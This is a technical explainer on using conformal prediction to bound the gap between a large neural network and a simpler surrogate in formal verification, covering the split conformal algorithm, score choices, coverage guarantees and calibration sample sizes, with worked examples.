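# Conformal prediction for bounding approximation error in neural network verification

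## Why a small network is verified in place of a large one

To verify a neural network is to prove mathematically that its outputs have a certain property for every input in some set. Software can do this for many small networks and a few large ones, but it runs out of time or memory on others. One alternative is to verify a simpler network that imitates the large one, and then bound how far their outputs can differ. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, computes such a bound from random samples, but the bound covers most inputs rather than all of them.

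### What a verifier proves

An image classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. Suppose it labels a photograph "cat". The input set contains every image that can be made by changing each of the photograph's pixel values by at most 1/255 of the full brightness range, a change too small for a person to notice. The property to prove is that the network labels every image in this set "cat". Testing cannot prove this because there are too many images. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images, consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if each number can only stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible pictures has 1,466 digits, so a verifier has to treat the set as a whole.

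The neural network verification problem now has a standard form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the field's annual contest, defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier may prove that the property holds, find a counterexample (an actual input for which it fails), or run out of time without an answer.

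Many verifiers get their proofs from a reachable set, a set that contains every output the network can give on the input set. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, write the requirement for a network f and an input set I as

x ∈ I ⇒ f(x) ∈ R_f(I).

If the lowest "cat" score anywhere in R_f(I) is above the highest score of every other class, the label cannot change and the proof is complete. The reachable set may be larger than the true set of outputs, and often is, because a larger set is easier to compute than the exact one. If it is too large, the score ranges overlap and the verification is inconclusive, even if no photograph is misclassified. Leaving out even one possible output is worse, because the verifier can then certify a network that fails.

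### Where verifiers stop

Most of these networks use ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each ReLU has two modes, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes, each with its own linear formula. ACAS Xu, an old benchmark of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has 300 neurons per network and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number.

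Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has an algorithm that is fast in every case. A benchmark that Edoardo Manino contributed to the 2026 contest turns one of these problems, 3-SAT, into a verification problem. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for a list of variables so that every clause in a logical formula is true. Manino converts the formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, where each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Half of the network computes the formula, so that the first output reaches 1 when the inputs satisfy it. The other half makes the second output positive whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1. The formula then has a solution exactly when some input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, so a verifier that was always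 right and fast would also solve 3-SAT fast. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, inspired the construction.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and practical instances are often easier. The table shows Ladner and colleagues' results for α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 contest, on four benchmarks. The tool propagates upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, and when the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases.

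| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks (small images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers (small images) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is nearly two thousand times the size of the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGGNet16 instances. Part of the reason is that some of those instances alter a single pixel, whereas the transformer instances alter the whole image and were chosen after the benchmark's proposers had removed those that a simple method could verify. Another tool, ACT, returned a proof for all 200 transformer instances, but this result should be treated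 with some caution. The proposers had also removed the instances in which an attack found a counterexample, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose a wrong proof, and the organisers penalised ACT ten times on other benchmarks.

Even the best tools can fail on networks trained with verification in mind. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six such classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, and it timed out on 2,994. Kaulen then chose 60 of the questions for the contest, deliberately over-representing the hard ones, and no tool solved more than 38.

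Other networks lie well outside this range. A semantic segmentation network classifies every pixel of an image, with a score for each class at each pixel. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the documentation for the verifier NNV, gives the output size of one street-scene model as 256 × 512 × 19, or about 2.5 million scores. Controllers that steer a vehicle from camera images are difficult for a different reason. Verifying the whole system would require describing how thousands of pixels change as the vehicle moves, which Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) consider impractical in *Bridging Dimensions*.

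### A simpler function and its error

Let f be the large network. Someone builds a simpler function g, the surrogate, which imitates f on the input set and which a verifier can handle. The approximation error is the difference q(x) = f(x) − g(x), a vector with one entry for each output. It follows at once that

f(x) = g(x) + q(x).

The identity holds for any g, however poorly it approximates f, because q is defined as the difference f − g. If g(x) = 0, for example, then q = f and the original problem is unchanged.

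A proof about the surrogate g proves nothing about the large network f without a bound on the difference between their outputs. Suppose a verifier shows that the surrogate's "cat" score never falls below 4 and its "dog" score never rises above 2. If each of the large network's scores stays within 0.5 of the surrogate's, its "cat" score is at least 3.5 and its "dog" score is at most 2.5, so "cat" still wins. If the scores can differ by 1.5, the "cat" score could be as low as 2.5 and the "dog" score as high as 3.5, so "dog" might win.

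The surrogate must therefore approximate the large network closely enough that the error bound doesn't make the proof useless, yet be simple enough to verify. These requirements conflict. Even a small network can still be hard to verify. Hashemi and colleagues found that NNV ran out of time or memory on small ReLU surrogates once the input set allowed many pixels to vary.

It would be best to prove the bound on q as well, but q contains f. To bound f(x) − g(x) over the whole input set, a general-purpose verifier would have to work through every layer of both f and g, and it could not handle f alone. Geng and colleagues face the same problem with controllers. They write that finding the true gap between an image-based controller and a small imitation of it would mean solving optimisation problems over the space of images, so they estimate the gap statistically.

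### A bound for every input, or for most

How much one gives up by settling for statistics is clearest from a pair of definitions in Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*. For a single output, and with f and g as above, the strong condition is

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every x in the input set.

The weak condition needs one more ingredient, a sampling distribution W, which fixes how likely each part of the input set is to supply an input:

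Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ ] ≥ 1 − ε, when x is a random draw from W.

Fan and colleagues call a function that meets the strong condition a δ-surrogate model and one that meets the weak condition a (δ, ε)-probabilistic surrogate model. They propose the probabilistic kind because a δ-surrogate is generally hard to obtain. The probability 1 − ε is the coverage of the bound.

With ε = 0.0001, one random input in ten thousand may exceed the bound by any amount. Suppose f and g agree perfectly except in one corner of the input set, where the "dog" score of f jumps by 50, and W gives this corner a probability of one in a hundred thousand. Then δ = 0 is a valid bound with 99.999% coverage. If real inputs come from sensor noise that behaves like W, an engineer might accept a failure that rare. But an adversary who searches for the corner is not drawing inputs from W, so the coverage guarantee does not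 apply to those inputs.

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) states that a conformal set can be far from the full reachable set in Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of one set lies from the other set. In the example, that distance is close to 50. Increasing coverage does not necessarily reduce it, since the conformal set still leaves out the corner when coverage rises from 99% to 99.999%.

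### Conformal prediction in outline

Split conformal prediction turns a sample of errors into a bound of the weak kind. One draws random inputs that were not used to build the surrogate g, runs f and g on each, and records the size of the error. The "split" is this separation between the data for building and the data for measuring. One of the largest recorded errors then serves as the bound. This works because of symmetry. If 99 recorded errors and one new error are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the hundred is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one exceeds all the others with a probability of at most 1 in 100. The argument holds for any distribution of errors and however g was built. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, credit the technique to Shafer and Vovk and count this generality among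 its main attractions for verification. If g is a poor surrogate, the bound is wide but still valid. The argument's one requirement is that the new input come from the same source as the recorded ones.

### From simulated machines to segmentation networks

Fan and colleagues combined surrogates with conformal prediction in 2020 to study cyber-physical systems, machines such as cars or medical devices in which software controls a physical process. Their surrogate predicted a single number, the margin by which a simulated run of the machine meets its specification, rather than imitating a neural network. If the specification is that some quantity stay below 0.5 for ten seconds, the margin is the smallest value of 0.5 minus the quantity during that time, and a negative margin means a violation.

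They ran the simulator with random parameter values and fitted a regression model that predicts the margin from the parameters. The model could be a quadratic polynomial, a small neural network or a Gaussian process, a kind of regression that also estimates its own uncertainty. Conformal prediction then gave a distance d such that the true margin lies within d of the predicted one with probability at least 1 − ε. They counted a region of parameters as safe if the resulting range of margins was entirely positive, and as unsafe if it was entirely negative. If the range contained zero, they split the region and fitted a new model to each part. These models tend to be more accurate because each covers a smaller region. A later journal version, *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* by Qin, Xia and colleagues, compares these ranges with the output of risk-estimation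 methods.

The next surrogates imitated a system's full behaviour, not just a score for it. In 2023 and 2024, Navid Hashemi and co-authors used conformal prediction to compute reachable sets for systems whose motion is partly random. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes work of this type, in which a neural network is trained to approximate unknown dynamics and the method computes a reachable tube (a sequence of reachable sets over time) that holds for the real system with high confidence. In 2023, Geng and colleagues trained several small controllers to imitate one that works from images, verified the small ones, and widened the result by a conformal bound on the difference between them and the original.

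*Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (2025), by Hashemi, Samuel Sasaki and three co-authors, applies the approach to large segmentation networks, where the error has an entry for every class at every pixel. The technique is now also available in general-purpose tools. Two of the thirteen verifiers in the 2026 contest, NNV and its Python successor n2v, offer conformal verification alongside their deterministic methods. NNV's developers say conformal verification handles larger networks and inputs better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

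## Turning sampled errors into a bound for each output

Split conformal prediction sorts errors by size, so it needs one number for each sampled input. The approximation error q(x) has an entry for each output, and some networks have millions of outputs. The nonconformity score reduces these entries to a single number. Any score gives a valid bound, but how tight the bound is depends largely on the score.

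### The algorithm

In their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) trace the split method to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Hashemi and colleagues use the version below for neural networks.

1. Build the surrogate g, for instance by training a small network on inputs and outputs of f. (If f has millions of outputs, this usually means compressing them first.)
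2. Compute the errors on a separate set of inputs. For each output k, choose a centre c_k, the average error, and a scale τ_k, the largest distance of any error from that average.
3. Draw m new inputs from the sampling distribution W. These are the calibration set.
4. Give each calibration input the score R = max over k of |q_k(x) − c_k| / τ_k.
5. Sort the scores so that R_1 is the smallest and R_m the largest. Compute the rank ℓ = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and take the score R_ℓ.
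6. Set the half-width for output k to σ_k = τ_k R_ℓ.

The resulting bound is

c_k − σ_k ≤ q_k(x) ≤ c_k + σ_k for every output k.

Adding g_k(x) throughout gives a range for the large network's output f_k(x).

The centre removes any constant bias. If the surrogate's "cat" score is always about 0.3 too low, then c_k is about 0.3 and the half-width only has to cover the variation around it. The scale makes outputs comparable. A score of 1 means that the worst output's error is as far from its centre as the largest distance seen for that output in step 2.

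Only the ratios between the scales matter. Doubling all of them halves every score, including R_ℓ, and leaves each σ_k unchanged. The bound would remain valid if step 2 reused g's training data, but the scales could then be useless. One of Hashemi and colleagues' surrogates moves the output of f to the nearest point in the convex hull of the training outputs (the smallest convex region that contains them). Training outputs are already in the hull, so they don't move, and every error on the training data is zero. In a test of this surrogate, they drew 10,000 more inputs just to set the scales.

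They also set a minimum for each scale, equal to a hundred-thousandth of the average deviation over all outputs, so that the score never divides by zero. Scores can still become very large, though. If an output's error never varied in step 2 but deviates by the average amount on a calibration input, that input gets a score of 100,000. If enough calibration inputs have scores this large that the score at rank ℓ is one of them, the bounds on all the other outputs become enormous.

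### An example with two outputs

Suppose the network outputs a "cat" score and a "dog" score. Both centres are 0, and the scales are 0.10 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog". With m = 19 and ε = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so R_ℓ is the second-highest of the 19 calibration scores. The table shows the three calibration inputs with the highest calibration scores.

| Rank | "Cat" error | Its size ÷ 0.10 | "Dog" error | Its size ÷ 0.40 | Score |
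|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | +0.05 | 0.50 | −0.46 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 18 | +0.125 | 1.25 | +0.20 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 19 | +0.03 | 0.30 | +0.56 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The 18th score is 1.25, so the half-widths are 0.10 × 1.25 = 0.125 for "cat" and 0.40 × 1.25 = 0.50 for "dog". Both errors on a new random input fall within these limits with a probability of at least 90%. If the surrogate's "cat" and "dog" scores on that input are 4 and 2, the resulting intervals for the large network's scores are 3.875 to 4.125 for "cat" and 1.5 to 2.5 for "dog".

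The input at rank 19 lies outside the bound because its "dog" error is 0.56. Its "cat" error is tiny, but the score depends only on the larger of the two ratios.

### Why the bound holds

After step 2, the surrogate, centres and scales no longer change, so the score is a fixed function of the input. The calibration inputs and the new input are independent draws from W. Their m + 1 scores are therefore independent draws from a single distribution. The proof needs only a weaker property, exchangeability, which means that reordering the scores does not change their joint distribution.

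We first assume that no two scores are equal, and call the new input's score R_new. When all m + 1 scores are sorted, R_new is equally likely to land in any of the m + 1 positions, by symmetry, so it lands in one of the first ℓ with probability ℓ/(m + 1).

Landing in the first ℓ positions is the same as not exceeding R_ℓ. If R_new is below R_ℓ, at most ℓ − 1 calibration scores are smaller than R_new, so its position is ℓ or earlier. If R_new is above R_ℓ, at least ℓ calibration scores are smaller, so its position is ℓ + 1 or later. Hence

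Pr[R_new ≤ R_ℓ] = ℓ/(m + 1) ≥ 1 − ε,

because ℓ is (m + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. This probability is an average over both the new input and the draw of the calibration set, so a particular calibration set can give somewhat more or less coverage.

The score R_new is the largest of the ratios |q_k(x) − c_k| / τ_k, so R_new ≤ R_ℓ exactly when |q_k(x) − c_k| ≤ τ_k R_ℓ = σ_k for every output k. The bounds on all the outputs therefore hold together with probability at least 1 − ε, regardless of how many outputs there are.

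Scores can tie if f and g agree exactly on part of the input set, since every input there has the same score. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the equality then becomes a lower bound, so ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, rounding up adds less than one rank, so the coverage is less than 1/(m + 1) above the target of 1 − ε. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives this upper limit for scores with a continuous distribution.

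The "+ 1" in the rank formula accounts for the new input. With m = 10 and ε = 0.1, taking the 90th percentile of the ten scores would select the ninth, for a coverage of only 9/11, or 82%. The formula gives 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, for a coverage of 10/11, or 91%.

With fewer than nine calibration inputs and the same ε, the required rank exceeds the number of calibration scores, so the bound is infinite. An infinite bound is valid but useless. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) handles this case by adding +∞ to the list of scores, so that the required rank always exists.

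### One score or a separate quantile for each output

The more obvious approach is to sort the errors of each output separately and take a quantile from each list. However, if each bound fails with probability ε, the probability that at least one fails can be much higher. The standard correction uses the union bound, or Boole's inequality, by which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. With n outputs, limiting each bound's failure probability to ε/n therefore keeps the probability of any failure at or below ε.

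In the example, each output is allowed a failure probability of 0.1/2 = 0.05. The rank becomes 20 × 0.95 = 19, so each half-width is the largest of that output's 19 errors, which is 0.125 for "cat" and 0.56 for "dog". These are only slightly worse than 0.125 and 0.50. A third output would raise the rank to 20, and since each output has only 19 errors, all three bounds would be infinite.

The union bound is generally finite only with at least n/ε − 1 calibration inputs. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* includes a street-scene model with 8,294,400 logits. A union bound over all of them at 99.9% coverage would need more than eight billion calibration inputs. Hashemi and colleagues use 8,000 for a model with this many outputs.

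Even where the union bound is feasible, it also produces larger regions than the target coverage requires. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) used it to bound the errors of a predicted path at several future moments. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) replaced it with the maximum of weighted errors, where the weights serve the same purpose as 1/τ_k. They compared the two methods on predictions of simulated pedestrians' positions at 20 moments and a simulated F-16 fighter jet's altitude at 25 moments, with a target of 95% coverage of the whole path. Over 100 trials, the maximum score gave average coverages of 95.6% for the pedestrians and 95.3% for the jet, while the union bound gave 99.5% and 99.3%.

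The improvement was greater for the pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest this is because the pedestrian errors have longer tails. The union bound requires the 99.75th percentile of the errors at each moment, which, with roughly 600 calibration paths, is the largest error observed.

Scales or weights need to come from data that is not used for calibration. Otherwise the calibration errors help to define the score and the new error does not, which breaks the symmetry between them. Suppose each scale in the two-output example were the largest of that output's 19 calibration errors. No calibration score could then exceed 1, and a bound at rank 19 would appear to have 95% coverage. But a new input breaks the bound whenever its error on either output is larger than all 19 calibration errors for that output. This has a probability of 1 in 20 for each output, so the bound could fail up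 to 10% of the time. With millions of loosely related outputs, almost every new input would break the bound on at least one of them.

Cleaveland and colleagues avoid this by splitting their calibration data. On one part, they use an optimisation program to find the weights that give the smallest bound, and they calibrate on the other. In the F-16 test, using more of the 1,000 calibration trajectories for the weights made the regions slightly smaller, but coverage varied more between trials. Hashemi and colleagues' rule uses the largest deviation in step 2. It is cruder but needs only one pass through the errors, which matters when there are millions of outputs.

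Some applications do not guarantee joint coverage. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction*, Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2024) put error bars on surrogates for weather forecasting and physics simulations, some with more than 20 million outputs. They calibrate each output separately, without correcting for the number of outputs. If each error bar has 95% coverage, about a million values in a forecast of 20 million can be expected to fall outside their error bars. This may not matter to a forecaster interested in one place, but a proof about a whole segmented image needs all the bounds to hold at once.

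### Other scores and what they cost

The simplest alternative is to set every scale to 1, which gives all outputs the same bound. This avoids having to choose scales, but the output with the largest errors determines the width for all of them. In the example, the unscaled scores of the three inputs in the table are 0.46, 0.20 and 0.56. No other input has an error above 0.46, so the 18th score and both half-widths are 0.46. The "dog" bound is a little tighter than before, and the "cat" bound is nearly four times as wide. A common bound is reasonable if the outputs have errors of similar size.

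Often only one direction of error matters. To prove that "cat" beats "dog", one needs to know how far the "cat" score might fall below the surrogate's and how far the "dog" score might rise above it. Dubey, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, give the version for a single output, which uses the signed error in place of its absolute value. For the two outputs here, the score would be

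R = max( −q_cat(x)/0.10, q_dog(x)/0.40 ).

A signed ratio is never larger than its absolute value, so with the same scales the one-sided bound is never wider than the two-sided one. In the example it is narrower, because the input at rank 18 had a large "cat" error in the harmless direction and its score drops from 1.25 to 0.50. The 18th score is now at most 1.15, so the half-widths are at most 0.115 and 0.46. The one-sided bound doesn't limit errors in the other direction, so one must decide what to prove before calibrating.

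A fixed half-width is wider than necessary for inputs on which the surrogate is accurate and too narrow for the others. Dividing the error by a scale τ(x) that depends on the input gives a half-width of R_ℓ τ(x) instead. Bounds that vary with a vehicle's state use the same idea. Conformalized quantile regression trains models to predict a low and a high percentile of the output. The conformal step then moves both ends of the predicted range by the same amount, outwards if the range was too narrow and inwards if it was too wide.

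Both methods need extra models, whereas the absolute error requires only the surrogate, as Gopakumar and colleagues point out. Quantile regression, as they apply it, takes three trained models, and a scale that depends on the input takes a model that predicts its own uncertainty. Verification is also harder, because enlarging the surrogate's reachable set by the error bound requires knowing how large τ(x) can become anywhere in the input set. Using its maximum everywhere would be safe but would lose much of the benefit of a bound that varies with the input.

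Input-dependent scales do not guarantee the right coverage in each part of the input set either. Dubey and colleagues found this with surrogates for scattering amplitudes, quantities physicists use to calculate how likely a collision in the Large Hadron Collider is to produce particular particles. A surrogate takes microseconds to approximate an amplitude that can take hours to calculate exactly. Before calibration, one surrogate's error bars were too wide for common, low-energy collisions and too narrow for rare, high-energy ones. Ordinary conformal calibration brought average coverage to the 68% target by narrowing all the error bars, which reduced coverage of the rare collisions even further.

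One remedy is Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides the inputs into regions and calibrates each one separately. The coverage guarantee then applies in every region, but each region needs enough calibration inputs, and the regions where surrogates fail tend to have few samples. Dubey and colleagues' own method, FALCON, draws 100 fresh inputs in each of ten energy regions, computes a conformal threshold for each region, and interpolates between the thresholds to get a function h(x). If the score is based on scaled errors, FALCON then divides it by h(x) and calibrates as usual on 5,000 other inputs.

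Dividing the score by h(x) preserves the guarantee, because h does not depend on the calibration inputs and the rank argument still applies to the new score. Using h(x) directly as the bound would lose the guarantee. FALCON's coverage stayed close to 68% across the energy range until there were too few samples to measure it. This local accuracy is an experimental finding, since the theorem guarantees only average coverage, and it depends on the error varying smoothly between regions. Dubey and colleagues expect the number of regions to limit the method in higher dimensions, so it is hard to see how it would work for an image in which thousands of pixels vary.

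For classifiers, there is also the option of comparing probabilities rather than logits. Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference*, consider a small model on an edge device, such as a phone, and a large model in the cloud that the device cannot consult while running. Let p(y|x) be the small model's probability for class y and p*(y|x) the large model's. The score is a divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

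R(x) = Σ_y p*(y|x) ln[ p*(y|x) / p(y|x) ],

which is zero only if the two models agree exactly. Huang and colleagues compute it on a set of unlabelled inputs before deployment and take the score at rank ℓ as a threshold γ. On a new input, the device forms the set of all distributions whose divergence from its own is at most γ. Such a set of distributions is called a credal set, and the method is called conformalized distillation for credal inference. By the rank argument, the set contains the large model's distribution with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee is about agreement with the large model, so if the large model is wrong, the set is built around a wrong answer.

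Suppose γ = 0.05 and the small model gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The set then includes (0.7, 0.3), whose divergence is 0.028, but excludes (0.6, 0.4), whose divergence is 0.105. If the small model instead gives 0.98 and 0.02, the set excludes even (0.88, 0.12). The same threshold therefore allows a change of ten percentage points when the small model is unsure but not when it is confident, without requiring an extra model.

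The device can abstain when the set is too large, or it can reduce the set to a single distribution. To reduce it, Huang and colleagues find the lowest and highest probability of each class within the set, then take the value at the same fraction of every range, choosing the fraction so that the probabilities add up to 1. On images, this lowered the expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) by about 4%, with no loss of accuracy.

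The set's shape is a drawback for verification. A box immediately gives a range for each output, but with this set one has to search for the extremes. Huang and colleagues search with a grid or random samples, on tasks with three classes. Such a search can miss the true extremes, so a proof would need a more exact method.

### What a poor surrogate does to the bound

The rank argument does not require g to be accurate. If every error in the two-output example were ten times as large, the same scales would give an 18th score of 12.5 and half-widths of 1.25 and 5.0. Scales of 1.0 and 4.0 would bring the score back to 1.25 but give the same larger half-widths. Coverage would still be at least 90%, but the wider bounds can prevent a proof. For the earlier surrogate, with a "cat" score of at least 4 and a "dog" score of at most 2, "cat" stays ahead with half-widths of 0.125 and 0.50, but the proof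 is inconclusive with 1.25 and 5.0.

Huang and colleagues tested this by stopping the training of a small image classifier at different points, so that its accuracy ranged from 70% to 90%, compared with about 96% for the large model. When the target coverage was 90%, actual coverage stayed near 90% for every version of the small model, while the credal sets became smaller as accuracy rose. They found the same pattern in a language task, where they varied the small model's quality by storing its weights with less precision.

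Hashemi and colleagues also tested the case with no surrogate, setting g = 0 and putting a box around the outputs of f. The network had 784 inputs, 60 hidden layers and two outputs. They used 200,000 calibration inputs and rank 199,998, which is higher than the formula requires and makes the bound more reliable. By the rank argument, 3 in 200,001 new inputs, or about 15 in a million, should fall outside. Of a million fresh inputs, 13 fell outside the box and 12 fell outside the region they computed with a surrogate. Coverage was almost the same, but the region with the surrogate followed the shape of the outputs much more closely. Surrogates therefore have to be compared by their half-widths, because coverage on fresh inputs doesn't measure their quality.

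## What the coverage guarantee promises and how many samples it takes

The 90% coverage in the two-output example is an average over every calibration set the random draw could have produced. An engineer normally draws one calibration set, computes one bound and uses it for every later input. If the 19 calibration inputs happen to have unusually small approximation errors, that bound will be too narrow.

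### Three statements about coverage

Marginal coverage is the average success rate over random draws of the calibration inputs and the new input. Suppose a thousand engineers each draw 19 calibration inputs, compute a bound and check it on one new input. On average, about 900 of these checks succeed. The rank argument proves only this average. According to *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026), the guarantee applies only to a predictor that has not yet been calibrated.

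Calibration-conditional coverage belongs to one particular bound. It is the probability C that a new input from W falls inside that bound. Since C depends on which calibration inputs came up, a guarantee about it needs a second probability, the confidence 1 − β:

Pr[ C ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − β.

The outer probability is over the draw of the calibration set, and C itself is a probability over the new input.

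Input-conditional coverage is the probability, over the draw of the calibration set, that the bound covers the error at a particular input x. Split conformal prediction does not guarantee 90% coverage for every x separately, so coverage may be lower at the inputs where the surrogate is worst.

### The coverage of the bound actually computed

Let F(r) be the probability that a random input has a score of at most r. The bound R_ℓ then has coverage C = F(R_ℓ). If the scores have a continuous distribution, F turns each score into its percentile, and the percentiles of m random inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. So C is the ℓ-th smallest of m independent uniform random numbers, whatever the network, the surrogate or the sampling distribution.

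This number is below 1 − ε exactly when at most m − ℓ of the m numbers are above 1 − ε. Each is above it with probability ε, so how many are above it follows a binomial distribution, and

Pr[ C < 1 − ε ] = Σ (m choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(m−i), summed from i = 0 to m − ℓ.

The ℓ-th smallest of m uniform numbers follows a Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ) distribution. The sum above is its distribution function at 1 − ε, and the confidence is one minus that sum. The distribution's mean, ℓ/(m + 1), is the marginal coverage from the rank argument.

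In the two-output example, m = 19, ℓ = 18 and ε = 0.1. The bound falls short of 90% coverage if at most one of the 19 calibration inputs is among the worst 10% of all inputs. The probability of this is

0.9¹⁹ + 19 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁸ = 0.135 + 0.285 = 0.42.

The confidence is therefore only about 58%, and one calibration set in twenty gives coverage below about 77%. Using the highest score instead of the second-highest would raise the confidence to 86% and increase the half-widths from 0.125 and 0.50 to 0.14 and 0.56.

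In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) proved the binomial formula for split conformal prediction and showed that it also follows from work on tolerance limits that goes back to Samuel Wilks in 1941. If scores can tie, the formula is conservative. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the Beta distribution then bounds the coverage from below.

The result depends on splitting the data between fitting and calibration. Full conformal prediction, an older version, uses the same data for both. Its marginal guarantee still holds, but *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) cites a theorem by Bian and Barber that the coverage for a given dataset can be arbitrarily bad without further assumptions.

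Measured coverage varies because both the calibration set and the test set are finite. In the earlier test without a surrogate, the expected failure rate is 15 per million, with a standard deviation of about 9 per million between calibration sets. Counting failures among a million test inputs adds variation with a standard deviation of about 4. The 13 observed failures are therefore within the normal range, as 25 would have been.

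### How many calibration inputs are enough

The rank formula ℓ = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ is designed only for average coverage. With 8,000 calibration inputs and a target of 99.9%, it gives rank 7,993, and the confidence that coverage reaches the target is about 55%. Hashemi and colleagues instead choose m, ℓ and ε freely and calculate the confidence from the Beta distribution. They call the result an ⟨ε, ℓ, m⟩ guarantee. Rank 7,999, which VeriVITAL uses as an example, raises the confidence in 99.9% coverage to 99.7%. Coverage falls short only if the calibration set includes at most one of the worst 0.1% of inputs, when the expected number is eight. VeriVITAL's other example uses 100,000 calibration inputs and rank 99,999, which gives 99.99% coverage with 99.95% confidence.

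A higher rank means a wider bound. With more calibration inputs, one can discard more of the highest scores at the same confidence, which narrows the bound. For 99.9% coverage with 95% confidence, 2,995 inputs allow no discards, 8,000 allow three and 100,000 allow 83. With 100,000 inputs, the bound is close to the true 99.9th percentile of the scores and no longer depends on a few extreme scores.

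The smallest possible calibration set is the one for which the largest score has to serve as the bound. This bound falls short only if none of the m inputs is among the worst fraction ε, which has probability (1 − ε)^m. Setting this to at most β gives

m ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε), or roughly ln(1/β)/ε.

At 95% confidence, this is about 3/ε.

| Target coverage | Largest score, 95% confidence | Largest score, 99.9% confidence | Second-largest score, 95% confidence |
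|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (ε = 0.01) | 299 | 688 | 473 |
| 99.9% (ε = 0.001) | 2,995 | 6,905 | 4,742 |
| 99.99% (ε = 0.0001) | 29,956 | 69,075 | 47,437 |

Raising coverage takes many more calibration inputs than raising confidence. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the number of inputs by 2.3, while each additional nine of coverage multiplies it by ten. The size of the network and the number of outputs don't change how many inputs are needed, although they do affect how long each one takes to run.

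Simplified formulas can require far more calibration inputs than necessary. For 99.9% coverage with 95% confidence, the exact sum gives 2,995 inputs. Vovk gives a formula that requires about 1.5 million, based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its mean. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) gives a better formula, which requires 5,992. Any statistics package can compute the exact sum, so there is little reason to use either formula.

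Even when calculated exactly, the number of samples needed to guarantee that failures are very rare is large. Showing with 95% confidence that a bound fails on at most one input in a million takes about three million calibration inputs. For one in a billion, it takes about three billion, which would take almost a year at a hundred runs a second.

A smaller calibration set gives little information about failures rarer than its target rate. In the earlier example, the "dog" score jumps by 50 in a corner that has probability one in a hundred thousand under W. A calibration set of 29,956 inputs misses this corner 74% of the time, which gives the engineer a narrow bound. If an input lands there and the largest score is used as the bound, the bound becomes enormous. Both bounds have at least 99.99% coverage, so the engineer can't tell from the guarantee whether the calibration set included the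 corner.

### When calibration data are scarce

For neural network surrogates, adding a calibration input usually takes only one run of f and one of g. Calibration can take far longer if f is a slow simulation, or if the engineer wants a separate bound for each of many regions. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) address this case in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. They simulated a surrogate with normally distributed errors and calibrated it 10,000 times, and the coverages matched the Beta distribution. With 100 calibration points and a 90% target, nearly half of the bounds covered less than 90%, and about one in ten covered less than 86%.

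They propose choosing a minimum acceptable coverage and a confidence, then using the lowest rank that achieves both. With 100 points, a minimum of 90% and 95% confidence, this is rank 96 instead of 91. (Their printed equation for this search sets the Beta distribution function equal to the confidence, but it should be equal to one minus the confidence.) The higher rank gives a wider bound, and if it's too wide to be useful, they suggest lowering either the minimum coverage or the confidence.

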